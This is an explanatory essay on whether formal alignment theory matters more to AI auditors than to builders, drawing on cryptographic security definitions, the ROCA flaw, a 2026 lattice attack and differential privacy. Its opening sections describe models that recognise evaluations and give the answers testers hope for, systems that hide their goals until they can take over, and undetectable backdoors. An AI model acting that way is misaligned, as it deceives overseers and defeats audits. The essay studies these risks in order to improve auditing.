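# Whether alignment theory matters more for auditing AI systems than for building them

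## The question, and four ways a definition can be used

Alignment theory is the part of AI safety research that aims to define precisely what it would mean for an AI system to do what people intend, and to establish what could guarantee that it does. It consists of definitions, theorems and formal arguments, whereas most other alignment research consists of experiments on existing models. Its results might be used by builders, who design and train AI systems, or by auditors, who judge a finished system or the company behind it against a stated criterion. Auditors may work inside or outside that company. It is not obvious which group gains more from the theory.

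A team at an AI company that wants its language model to be honest can collect examples of honest and dishonest answers, train the model to prefer the honest ones, check how the new version behaves and repeat the process. The team can make a lot of progress without defining honesty, because people recognise many lies when they see them and each round shows whether the model is improving. If a regulator then asks an outside auditor to certify that the finished model is honest, the auditor has to decide what counts as a lie, for example whether a confident guess or flattery does. The auditor has a few weeks with the model and must sign a statement that covers future conversations.

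Scott Aaronson's *Theory and AI Alignment* explains why that signature is hard to give. Aaronson is a theoretical computer scientist who spent two years working on alignment at OpenAI and now leads an alignment group at the University of Texas. He points out that any model a reputable company releases will already have said in testing that it wants only to be helpful, harmless and honest. The model may keep acting that way after release, or it may have recognized that it was being tested (researchers call this evaluation awareness) and given the answers its testers hoped for. The transcripts could look the same in both cases. Builders also face this problem if they want the model's honesty to outlast training.

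### Why alignment has no agreed definition

Much of alignment theory is an attempt to state worries like this one precisely. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes inner alignment as the problem of ensuring that models do not generalise in misaligned ways, for instance by behaving well on training examples and badly elsewhere. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems that are smarter than their supervisors. In each case, theorists want to know what property would count as success and whether anyone could prove that a given system has it.

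"Alignment" refers to different properties across these problems. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, find three ideals that share the name. Under task reliability, a system is aligned if it competently does what its developers want. Under social judiciousness, a system is misaligned if its use creates or worsens harmful social trends, so a recommendation system that maximises clicks exactly as its designers wish can still be misaligned. The third ideal, takeover avoidance, concerns powerful future systems that pursue their own goals and hide them until humans can no longer interfere.

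These ideals can conflict. Reducing hallucination, the tendency of language models to make up facts, makes a model more reliable and may cut misinformation. But Jha and colleagues note that someone worried about takeover may object to this work unless it comes with specific countermeasures, because it also makes the model more competent.

Even a single ideal can be read in several ways. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, observes that an "intention" can be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, or an outcome that the user would have endorsed. Unless someone fixes the meaning beforehand, almost any harm can be called "unintended" afterwards. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. Judged by what was known then, the system was aligned. If transformers later did severe damage,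 a judge who looked only at consequences would have to call it misaligned. Courts avoid this problem in negligence cases by judging people on what they could have known when they acted, and Großmann wants the same rule for alignment. Gabriel and Keeling propose instead to align AI with principles that come out of a fair process, without first settling whose values are right. Großmann finds that more plausible than a single correct value system, but thinks it moves the difficulty to defining a fair process.

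### Evaluation, audit and certification

An evaluation is a test that measures how a model behaves or what it can do. An audit is broader. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a qualified party's systematic examination of an organisation's records, technology, activities and claims, to establish whether its statements are accurate or whether it meets the applicable standards. For example, if an evaluation put a thousand trick questions to a model, an auditor could investigate who chose the questions, whether the company had trained the model on them and what it did about the bad answers.

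Certification is a formal statement that comes at the end. *Conformity assessment*, from the international standards body ISO, defines it as an independent body's written assurance that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. It distinguishes certification from testing, which only determines some characteristic, as a blood test does.

Someone therefore has to supply the requirements. Brundage and colleagues say that auditing depends on a meaningful set of standards, and that verifying a company's claims is of little use if the claims are trivial, such as "we thought about safety before deploying this system". An auditor can fall back on the company's policies, the law or industry practice, but these may not contain a usable definition of honesty.

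What an auditor can find also depends on access. Black-box access lets an auditor only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access lets them inspect the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) and its internal activity. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that white-box access allows stronger automated attacks, study of the mechanisms behind a bad behaviour, and further training to bring out dormant capabilities. It also calls for "outside-the-box" access, meaning documentation, training data and the results of internal tests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum an audit needs, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system, works whatever is inside it, and shows the behaviour that users would meet. Casper and colleagues in effect reply that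 a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning stays biased.

Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) makes the best-known argument that auditing should reduce risk. Apollo audits AI systems itself, so it has a stake in the answer. It argues that without good evaluations, a company may unknowingly release a misaligned system, and if the system is powerful enough, the first mistake could be a catastrophe. Alignment is then a "single-shot" problem. If auditors can catch misaligned systems during training or before release, builders can try a method, learn whether it made the model less deceptive, and try another. Audit results could also persuade governments to act, and the prospect of failing an audit could make companies more careful.

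All of this assumes that the audits work, and Apollo Research acknowledges several ways they might not. A company can use a clean audit to look safer than it is. If builders train against the tests, passing them is no longer good evidence of safety. Even without such training, the systems that pass every test may include those most competent at deception. Behavioural tests can at best prove that a system has a dangerous capability, so passing them cannot prove that it lacks one.

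### What testing alone can show

That last limit can be calculated. If a model fails on a fraction *p* of the inputs that an auditor might draw, and the auditor draws *n* of them independently, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is nearly 3. So after *n* clean tests, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Drug regulators require the same calculation when a trial finds no cases of a side effect, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

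Three thousand clean tests therefore support the claim that a model fails less than once in 1,000 times. An auditor needs three million to support a claim of less than once in a million. The difference matters at scale because a model that answers a hundred million questions a day and fails once in a thousand fails a hundred thousand times a day.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to eight widely used AI test suites. The largest had 2,100 items, too few to support the 1-in-1,000 claim. AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests, can only support a claim that the failure rate is under 1 in 174, even if the model passes every item. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass all 520 items 59% of the time.

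Real tests are usually weaker than the formula implies because their items are not independent. Test writers produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that handles one prompt tends to handle the others from the same template. The standard correction divides *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* measures how similar the results are within a template. With 25 prompts per template and a *ρ* of just 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 3,000 prompts provide about as much information as 880 independent ones, and the claim weakens to something like "under 1 in 290". Kaur treats this correction as a first approximation. Asking each question only once also weakens a test, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports estimated failure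 rates that are near zero when testers sample each prompt a few times and rise as they sample it more.

The bound also holds only for inputs like those in the test, which matters more than either of the previous points. If a model fails on one narrow kind of request that is very rare in the test set but very common among real users, a clean test result is almost no evidence of how often it will fail in use. Estimating that rate from the test requires an assumption about how test inputs relate to real ones. Kaur gives a reason to doubt that the two are similar: prompts in AdvBench and another popular benchmark resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled a sample of real users' queries. That sample reflects ordinary use, though, and the benchmarks may be closer to what attackers send.

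Kaur still concludes that tests have value. For a harm that occurs once in a hundred tries, 299 clean prompts are enough. Kaur also gives an illustration in which a team of skilled attackers would break an unsafe model nine times in ten and a safe one one time in ten. One failed campaign by that team is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed list aimed at a 1-in-1,000 harm. But an auditor has to know those two success rates to make this comparison, and companies almost never publish them.

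### Four uses of theory

When testing can't provide enough evidence, an auditor needs another basis for confidence, and so does a builder who wants more than a good test score. A definition or theorem can help in four ways.

A definition can give the builder a target. Designers can use a specification, a precise statement of the property a system must have, to compare designs before anyone builds them. But a target that is only nearly right can be dangerous. Großmann cites a formal result by Skalse and colleagues that optimising a stand-in for the true goal can make a system do worse on the true goal, except under strong conditions. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, performance first improved and then fell as the optimisation got stronger.

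An auditor can use the same specification as a pass-or-fail test, but only if the auditor can tell, with the access and time available, whether a system passes. Deciding where to draw the line between passing and failing may take judgement. Großmann gives the example of work on removing bias from the word associations that language software learns. The researchers used judgement rather than a formula when they removed the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female", a choice most people would agree with.

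Theory can also supply a certificate. Computer scientists use the word for evidence that one party produces, perhaps with great effort, and another can check easily, not for a document an inspector issues. Aaronson's watermarking scheme is a modest working example. A language model picks each next word partly by chance. The scheme keeps the probabilities the same but replaces the random choice with a function that uses a secret key, so anyone who holds the key can later recognise the model's text with more than 99.9% confidence. OpenAI never deployed the scheme, but Google DeepMind uses something very similar. The watermark is evidence of where a text came from, though translation software can remove it.

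A certificate of good behaviour is much harder to obtain. Aaronson discusses a conjecture by Paul Christiano, then at the Alignment Research Center, about a neural network that takes in 2*n* bits and puts out *n* numbers. An output in which every number is negative represents a catastrophe. If the outputs of a random network behave like coin flips, about one in 2^*n* of the 2^(2*n*) possible inputs should be catastrophic, or about 2^*n* in total. A network with none would be a remarkable coincidence unless something about its structure explained it. Christiano conjectures that in such a case there is always short, quickly checkable evidence that the network is not random. Aaronson doubts this and suspects that a network could be safe in this sense for a reason nobody can decipher.

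A related question is what a builder should give an auditor, and whether a short digest of the training process could let the auditor compute things that are impractical to compute from the final weights alone. Aaronson has a possible counterexample based on RSA encryption, where a suitable digest exists but nobody knows how to compute it without factoring a very large number.

Finally, theory can prove that a task is impossible, or too slow to be practical. Goldwasser and colleagues argued in 2022 that, for certain kinds of model and under standard cryptographic assumptions, a builder can plant a backdoor (a hidden trigger for some chosen behaviour) that no inspector could find in any reasonable time. Aaronson reports that other researchers have since found technical problems in the paper. If the result stands, auditors could miss such backdoors, though a builder might also use one to hide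 a shutdown command from the model itself. Großmann collects further results of this kind, including Agarwal's proof that checking a non-trivial alignment property over every possible input is NP-hard even for simple networks, so no known method is fast in all cases. As Großmann says, these results concern the worst case, and particular systems may be easy to check.

### Auditors, builders or both

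The case that theory matters more to auditors begins with how builders have made progress. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay sceptical of mathematical approaches, says that deep learning has advanced empirically, "often via dumb hacks and intuitions". If so, builders lose little by ignoring theory, since they can try things and keep what works. An auditor who must vouch for behaviour outside the tests has no such feedback until it is too late. Aaronson comes close to this position, and thinks theoretical computer science can most clearly help inspectors work out what they can learn from a network's weights, in a reasonable time, that they could not learn by querying it. But Aaronson does not say whether theory matters more for auditing or for building, and fears that methods supported only by experiments will fail against a superintelligence, which is a concern for builders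 too.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives priority to the builder. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, a 2023 interview, Russell describes working towards general-purpose AI that is "well-founded, interpretable, and provably safe", as an alternative to the opaque systems that large companies train. The London Futurists podcast titled its episode with Russell "Don't try to make AI safe; instead, make safe AI". The slogan has a good logical basis. By Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide how an arbitrary program will behave. A builder can avoid this problem by choosing a program that comes with a proof, but an auditor has to work with whatever program they are given. However, to adopt Russell's approach, companies would have to give up the methods that made their systems powerful. The alternative would need to be powerful too, and in 2023 Russell still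 described showing this as a goal.

Others would reject the choice between auditing and building. Großmann borrows a distinction between forward alignment, which is training a system to be aligned, and backward alignment, which is evaluating and governing the result and then revising what the next system must satisfy. The two form a cycle, and Großmann doubts that anyone can guarantee either in open-ended use, since a vague target undermines both. Apollo Research is more hopeful but also connects the two, because an audit gives builders extra attempts only if its findings go back into training, though this feedback is also how builders come to overfit to audits.

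Encryption, data privacy, flight control and algorithmic fairness have had precise definitions for much longer than AI safety has, so we can test these positions against their history. If auditors gain more, there should be definitions that helped them find faults in products whose makers had managed well enough without those definitions. Russell's side would expect the largest gains in the designs, including designs that no inspector could have checked afterwards. If auditing and building cannot be separated, it should be hard to find a definition that remained useful for one long after it had failed for the other.

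## Encryption: a definition of security, and certified chips that were insecure

In the early days of modern cryptography, designers argued informally that a cipher was hard to break, and people trusted it until someone broke it, so an inspector had almost nothing to check. *Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) replaced this standard with a definition of what an attacker must be unable to do. The definition also covers attacks nobody has thought of yet.

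Goldwasser and Micali had noticed that an encryption scheme could make it hard to recover a message without the secret key and still leak information. It might protect random numbers but not English sentences, which have a familiar structure. It might also hide the message as a whole while revealing parts of it. They wanted to use encryption for applications such as playing poker over the telephone, where leaking the suit of a single card would ruin the game.

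### The guessing game

Cryptographers now usually state the definition as a game between an attacker and a challenger, who follows the rules honestly. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching secret key can decrypt it. The game then goes as follows:

1. The challenger generates a public key and a secret key, and gives the attacker the public one.
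2. The attacker picks two messages of the same length.
3. The challenger flips a coin to choose one of the messages, encrypts it and sends the attacker the result.
4. The attacker does whatever calculations it can in a realistic amount of time, then guesses which message it received.

An attacker who guesses blindly is right half the time, so cryptographers measure an attacker's success by its advantage, |Pr[correct guess] − 1/2|. A scheme is secure if every efficient attacker has a negligible advantage. An attacker is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the key length *k*. An advantage is negligible if it eventually shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in *k*.

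An attacker can always win this game against the original form of RSA, the best-known public-key scheme. RSA encrypts a message *m* as *m*^*e* mod *n*, the remainder when *m*^*e* is divided by *n*, where *n* and *e* make up the public key. Suppose that *n* = 33 and *e* = 3, a toy key, and that voters send 2 for "yes" and 5 for "no". A "yes" always becomes 8, because 2^3 = 8, and a "no" always becomes 26, the remainder when 5^3 = 125 is divided by 33. The attacker picks these two messages, encrypts both with the public key and checks which result matches the one it received. This gives it an advantage of 1/2, the maximum.

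This attack breaks any public-key scheme that always encrypts the same message in the same way, however long the key is. An auditor can therefore reject such a scheme after reading its description, without running any tests. The builder also learns that encryption has to involve randomness.

Goldwasser and Micali also defined semantic security, which is closer to what users want. It requires that seeing an encrypted message barely helps an attacker work out anything about the original message. For example, if 70% of voters choose "no", an attacker can be right 70% of the time by always guessing "no", and seeing the encrypted vote must not noticeably raise that figure. Reyzin, in *Notes for BU CAS CS 538*, gives the theorem that a scheme is semantically secure if and only if it is secure in the guessing game. Builders and auditors can therefore work with the simple game and get the broader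 guarantee.

### How a reduction works

Goldwasser and Micali built a scheme that meets this definition if it is hard to tell squares from non-squares modulo a number whose prime factors are secret. The public key contains *n*, the product of two secret primes *p* and *q*, and a number *y* that is not a square modulo *n*. The sender picks a random *x*, then sends *x*² mod *n* for a 0 or *yx*² mod *n* for a 1. Someone who knows *p* and *q* can quickly tell squares from non-squares. Nobody knew an efficient way to do it without them, because *y* is chosen so that the one easy test does not work.

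A toy version uses *p* = 3, *q* = 11 and *y* = 2. If the sender picks *x* = 5, a 0 becomes 25 and a 1 becomes 17. If the sender picks *x* = 7, they become 16 and 32. The receiver divides the number by 3. A remainder of 1 means the bit was 0, and a remainder of 2 means it was 1. With large primes, each bit has a huge number of possible encryptions, so an attacker gains nothing by encrypting both messages and comparing the results with the ciphertext.

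To show that no other attack works either, Goldwasser and Micali assumed that one did. Suppose an attacker can find two 100-bit messages whose encryptions it can tell apart. The first message can be changed into the second one bit at a time, in at most 100 steps. Because the attacker responds differently to the encryptions of the first and last messages, at least one step must account for a hundredth or more of the total change in its response. The messages before and after that step differ in a single bit.

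Now suppose we have a number *z* that may or may not be a square. We encrypt the 99 bits that the neighbouring messages share, put *z* in the remaining position and show the result to the attacker. Its response will correctly indicate whether *z* is a square slightly more often than a random guess would. So anyone who could break the encryption could also make progress on the number problem, which Goldwasser and Micali assumed nobody can solve efficiently.

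Cryptographers call this kind of argument a reduction. It gives the builder a proof, but a conditional one, since nobody has proved that the problem is hard. In *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan (2026) call this "win-win" because either the scheme is secure or someone has broken the assumption. They quote Micali's remark, "Either way, science wins", but a break could still harm a bank that had relied on the scheme. For the auditor, a reduction replaces an endless list of possible attacks with a proof to check and a problem that many mathematicians have already tried to solve.

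Testing cannot show that a cipher meets the definition. The definition requires that no efficient algorithm can tell the output from random bits, and a set of tests contains only a few of those algorithms. If a device used the standard cipher AES with a key of all zeros, its output would pass tests that count ones and zeros or search for repeated patterns, but anyone who guessed the key could read everything. The 3/*n* rule for clean tests does not apply either, because it covers only inputs drawn at random, and attackers choose theirs. Boneh and Shoup (2016), in *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography*, warn that "no amount of unit testing" will uncover a security vulnerability. That is a little too strong, because researchers found one of the worst flaws of the 2010s by studying a product's output.

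### The ROCA flaw in certified chips

RSA is secure only if attackers cannot factor *n*, which cryptographers usually assume is hard when *n* is the product of two large random primes. Finding such primes is slow on a smartcard, so Infineon, a German chipmaker, offered a shortcut called "Fast Prime" in its cryptographic software. *ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) showed that the resulting primes had a hidden structure that let an attacker calculate the secret key from the public key alone.

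The flaw had been present since at least 2012 in devices with two respected security certifications, FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria EAL 5+. Nemec and colleagues confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys, including some used for electronic identity documents and software signing, and thought the true number might be a hundred or a thousand times higher.

Each prime had the form *kM* + (65537^*a* mod *M*), where *M* is the product of the first 39 or more primes and only *k* and *a* varied from key to key. The product of two such primes has the same remainder on division by *M* as some power of 65537, which makes vulnerable public keys recognizable. For example, every power of 65537 leaves a remainder of 1 or 10 when divided by 11, so a vulnerable key must too, whereas an ordinary key is about equally likely to leave any remainder from 1 to 10. On division by 37, a vulnerable key can leave only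 1, 10 or 26, out of 36 possible remainders. An ordinary key would pass both checks about once in 60 times, and checking more primes makes false alarms extremely rare.

The structure also made factoring affordable. Nemec and colleagues estimated that a 1,024-bit key would take at most 97 days on one processor core and cost $40 to $80, while a 2,048-bit key would take at most about 141 years and cost $20,000 to $40,000. The expected time was about half as long. An attacker could also divide the work among many machines, and a thousand cores would factor a 2,048-bit key in under two months. Longer keys were not always safer, because factoring was practical for 2,048-bit keys but not for 1,500-bit keys.

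FIPS 140-2 is a US government standard for cryptographic modules. Common Criteria is an international scheme in which a laboratory evaluates a product against a document listing its security claims. The scheme's EAL number indicates how thorough the evaluation was, not how hard the product is to break. According to Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function*, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security certified the software library that contained Fast Prime, and the certification process revealed no mathematical weaknesses.

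This flaw was easy for evaluators to miss. The chips produced genuine primes, and the keys had the right length and worked. Tests of the random number generator would have found nothing wrong, since the flaw did not depend on it. Evaluators needed a reason to believe that Fast Prime's keys were as hard to factor as keys made from random primes. Infineon mentions "thorough reviews" before the algorithm came into use, but no such argument.

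By then, the theory was available to both builders and auditors. A builder who followed it would have noticed that the shortcut changed how the primes were chosen, so proofs about ordinary RSA keys no longer applied. An auditor could have asked whether anyone can tell these keys from properly random ones, and investigated that with only black-box access. Nemec and colleagues did something close to this. They exported large numbers of keys from smartcards and studied their statistics, without reverse-engineering the chip or its software. So theory could have helped the auditors as much as the builder, but only if the certification process had required someone to ask whether the keys looked random.

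### The dispute over provable security

Some cryptographers think that the theory can mislead people even when they apply it. In *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004), Koblitz and Menezes argue that the theorem-proof style of pure mathematics is "of limited relevance" to the security of public-key systems and often produces confusing papers. In some of their examples, they find convincing informal reasons to reject what the formal "proof" suggests. They kept writing critiques for a decade and a half, and survey them in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019).

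A definition of security can leave out a real attack. Goldwasser and Micali's definition covers only an attacker who listens. An attacker who can also alter messages can multiply an encrypted bit by the public number *y*, which turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. In the toy version, 25 becomes 50, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 33, and the receiver reads a 1 instead of a 0. An attacker could reverse a yes-or-no vote this way without learning what it was. The proof still holds, because it concerns only secrecy against a listener. Cryptographers later added a stronger game in which the attacker may ask for the decryption of any message except the one it has to guess. The attacker can win that game against Goldwasser and Micali's scheme by flipping the bit, asking for the decryption and flipping the answer back.

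Proofs can also be too loose to guarantee much about keys of a particular length, a problem cryptographers discuss under the name "tightness". Suppose the best method for solving a hard problem takes 2^80 steps, and a reduction solves it by running an attack on the scheme 2^40 times. The proof then rules out only attacks that take fewer than about 2^40 steps, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes. The scheme may still be secure, but the proof isn't a good reason to think so.

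In *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, Goldreich (2006) calls Koblitz and Menezes's claims "utterly wrong". Goldreich argues that rigour matters more in cryptography than elsewhere because the attacker acts after the designer has finished and looks for situations the designer did not expect. Intuition about normal conditions is therefore a poor guide. Koblitz and Menezes sometimes judge that a small change to a proven scheme, such as omitting one bit, is harmless. Goldreich replies that they cannot know this when the only known proof uses that bit.

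Goldreich blames past failures in encryption on bad definitions of security rather than on faulty proofs. Some texts called encryption secure if attackers could not discover the key, but a "scheme" that ignores the key and sends the message unchanged meets that definition. Others required only that attackers be unable to recover the whole message, which allows a scheme to encrypt the second half and send the first half unencrypted. People proved that schemes met definitions like these, and the schemes were later broken.

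That is a good defence of proofs, but it is less reassuring to an auditor, who has to know whether a definition is adequate before an attack shows that it isn't. Goldreich concedes that some attacks people once considered contrived, including unrestricted requests for decryption, later harmed real systems. He also concedes that the efficiency of a reduction matters, and that many people mistake the Random Oracle Model, an idealised model of hash functions, for evidence about real hash functions. The remaining dispute is mostly about how far to trust judgement on questions the proofs don't cover.

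The history of TLS, the protocol that protects web connections, supports Goldreich's view as it applies to builders. Kenneth Paterson and Thyla van der Merwe describe how designers of versions up to 1.2 tended to publish a version, wait for researchers to find attacks and then patch it, but invited formal analysis of the drafts for version 1.3, released in 2018. One team found that an attacker could impersonate a user under a proposed login mechanism, and the designers fixed this before release. However, in 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron found an attack on one mode of TLS 1.3 that tricks a device into talking to itself. Earlier proofs had missed it because they assumed that each shared key belonged to one client and one server, with fixed roles.

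### What the 2026 lattice attack did and did not break

Even a tight proof with a good definition loses its value if the problem it assumes is hard turns out to be easy. This has been a concern for post-quantum cryptography, which has to resist quantum computers. Two of the main US standards are ML-KEM, which browsers and messaging apps use to agree on secret keys, and ML-DSA, which is for digital signatures. Both rely on the difficulty of Module-LWE, the problem of recovering secret numbers from equations that contain small errors. Module-LWE is closely related to problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The standards use lattices with extra algebraic structure because the structure makes them more efficient.

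That structure might also help attackers. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) criticised a 2012 paper that claimed "very strong hardness guarantees" for a related problem, ring-LWE. The paper's proof assumes that certain problems are hard on ideal lattices, one kind of structured lattice. According to the blog, researchers have undermined the security of ideal lattices so much that no expert would now advocate relying on them.

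Then in November, Anthropic released a quantum algorithm that solves some structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, much faster than cryptographers had thought possible for very large instances. Anthropic had shared its results on November 16 with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), whose 21 listed members are cryptographers serving in a personal capacity. Two weeks later, CIRG published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

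The panel found that the attack is far from breaking ML-KEM or ML-DSA. For a fixed number of lattice components, its running time is *n*^O(log *n*), where *n* is the size of each component and is 256 in these standards. The O notation omits constants, which are enormous here. If the exponent were exactly log₂ *n*, the attack would take 256^8, or 2^64, operations, which would be alarming. The panel estimated that attacking even the smallest versions of the standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Older attacks need vastly less computation and are still far out of practical reach.

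Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the attack is faster than the alternatives only when *n* is extremely large. The standards keep *n* at 256 and gain security by adding components. CIRG also reported that Anthropic had found no better attacks using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attacks on unstructured lattices. Other results from the same work strengthened the case for unstructured lattices.

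The panel could be this specific because each standard specifies the mathematical problem it relies on and its exact parameters. Its members could identify which systems the attack might affect, estimate the resources it would need, and tell users of other systems to continue as before. Builders could use the same information to decide what to replace. The panel could not certify that the standards will stay secure. It expects someone to improve the attack soon, does not know whether improvements will extend to the standards, and recommends combining schemes that rely on different mathematics. NIST (2026), the agency that issues the standards, said on December 3 that it remained confident in them.

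That same week, US agencies disclosed that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) say that the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies have restricted access to the findings, which may well be prudent. But however precise the definitions are, outside cryptographers cannot check the consequences themselves the way CIRG did for the lattice attack.

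### Cryptographic definitions for AI agents

Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan propose using the same method for machine learning: define the task, the adversary and what would count as a trustworthy solution, then prove that a system is trustworthy if some assumption holds. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) attempts this for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. It represents any AI system, from a classifier to an agent, as an "AIOracle" with two procedures. LEARN turns training data into a model, and INFER uses the model to answer a prompt.

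Villa and colleagues then define two games. The completeness game tests whether the system does what it should when nobody is attacking it. The security game adds an adversary and lists its powers, such as inserting training data, altering prompts or seeing the model's internals. An auditor who reports that a system is secure would then have to say against which adversary, and reports on AI systems could usefully do this already. Villa and colleagues prove that builders can split the overall goal into separate requirements and combine modules that meet them. They also prove that current approaches to keeping training data confidential conflict with completeness, so a builder who wants to protect private data should leave it out of training or restrict who can see the outputs.

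Both games need a rule for deciding who has won. In the encryption game, anyone can check whether the attacker guessed the right message. Villa and colleagues instead assume a predicate *φ*, a test that returns true when an answer is helpful and harmless. They do not say how to compute it, and they argue that nobody can define correctness or usefulness algorithmically for general-purpose systems. Their example is an assistant that gives a correct but useless answer to "what is my next meeting?" by replying that it is the one after the current meeting.

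Different people would also choose different versions of *φ*. Without regulation, the developer chooses, and Villa and colleagues point out that if a developer decided its model should say that elephants can fly, a model that said so would meet its objectives. A builder can still use the framework with a narrow *φ*, such as a rule that an agent never sends a file outside the company, and an auditor could check the same rule. But an auditor who has to certify that a model is honest would first need a *φ* for honesty, which the framework does not supply.

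## Data privacy: one number for the builder and the auditor

Privacy was once as vague a goal as honesty. Organisations that published medical records usually removed the names and hoped this was enough. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney matched the gender, zip code and birth date in one such dataset against public voter rolls, and picked out the records of the governor of Massachusetts. Sweeney found that those three facts identify 87% of Americans, according to *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft for the US standards agency NIST. Nobody could have ruled out the attack by inspecting the medical records alone, because it depended on what other data was available.

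In 2006 Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith proposed differential privacy, a definition that avoids this problem. It applies to the computation that uses the data, and requires each possible result to be about as likely with any one person's record as without it.

### What ε and δ mean

Let *M* be a computation that involves some randomness, such as publishing a noisy average or training a model. Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them contains an extra person's record. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible outputs,

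Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

The parameter ε limits how much one person's record can change the probability of an outcome. If δ is negligible, adding someone's record can make an outcome at most 10.5% more likely when ε is 0.1, 2.7 times as likely when ε is 1, and almost 3,000 times as likely when ε is 8. *S* can be any set of outputs, including those that would let an insurer identify a patient, so nobody has to list the possible attacks. The guessing game for encryption doesn't require such a list either, but it allows an attacker only a negligible edge. Differential privacy allows a larger, quantified edge because a statistic that depended on nobody's data would be useless.

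The parameter δ allows for rare failures. A program that picks one of *n* records at random and publishes it in full satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/*n*, since each person has only a 1/*n* chance of exposure. But the program always exposes somebody, so a sensible δ is well below 1/*n*.

A survey can achieve differential privacy by having each person answer a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 3/4 and lie otherwise. A "yes" is then three times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1, and no single answer reveals much about the person who gave it. If 45% of a large group say yes, the analyst can still work out that the true answer is yes for about 40%, because 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.45.

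### How a builder trains a private model

Machine learning models can memorise their training data, and attackers can sometimes extract it. The standard defence is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. In ordinary training, the computer repeatedly takes a batch of examples and calculates a gradient for them, which is a list of small changes to the model's weights that would reduce its errors. DP-SGD modifies each step:

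1. Include each training example in the batch with some small probability *q*.
2. Calculate a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
3. Clip the gradients, which means shrinking any that are longer than a threshold *c* to length *c*.
4. Add the gradients together, add random noise with standard deviation σ*c* to every number in the total, and use the result to update the weights.

Clipping limits each example's effect on the total to at most *c*, and the noise hides effects of that size. The builder then calculates the total privacy loss over all the steps. The simplest method adds the ε values, so ten analyses with an ε of 0.1 each have a combined ε of at most 1. Theorists have found methods that give tighter bounds for DP-SGD.

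*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) gives a bound based on a closely related measure of privacy. For a run of *ℓ* steps, let *r* = *ℓ* ln(1 + *q*²(e^(1/σ²) − 1)). An attacker who begins with even odds that a record was in the training data can guess correctly with probability at most 1/2 + 1/2 · √((e^*r* − 1)/(e^*r* + 3)). With 1,000 steps, *q* = 0.01 and σ = 1, the bound is about 61%. Halving the noise raises the bound to 99.5%, which is almost no guarantee. A builder can calculate this bound before training and choose the amount of noise accordingly.

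Near and Darais warn that the noise added in private training usually makes models less accurate, sometimes significantly so, and that private training works best for simple models with very large training sets.

### How an auditor tests the claim

A proof of differential privacy gives an upper bound on leakage, but only if the proof is right and the code does what the proof assumes. Ordinary software tests can't easily check the code, because they compare a program's output with an expected output, and a differentially private program's output is supposed to be random. Two common bugs, according to NIST, are adding the wrong amount of noise and miscalculating how much one record can affect the result.

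An auditor can instead attack the system. In a membership inference attack, the auditor looks at a trained model and guesses whether a particular record was in its training data. Let *S* be the set of models for which the auditor guesses "yes". The probability of landing in *S* is the true positive rate (TPR) when the record was in the data, and the false positive rate (FPR) when it was not. The definition then requires TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, which rearranges to

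ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

Suppose an attack correctly flags 20% of the models that trained on the record and wrongly flags 1% of those that did not. If δ is negligible, ε must be at least ln 20, or about 3.0. A builder who claimed an ε of 1 must be wrong, because the attack could then correctly flag at most 2.7% of the models that trained on the record.

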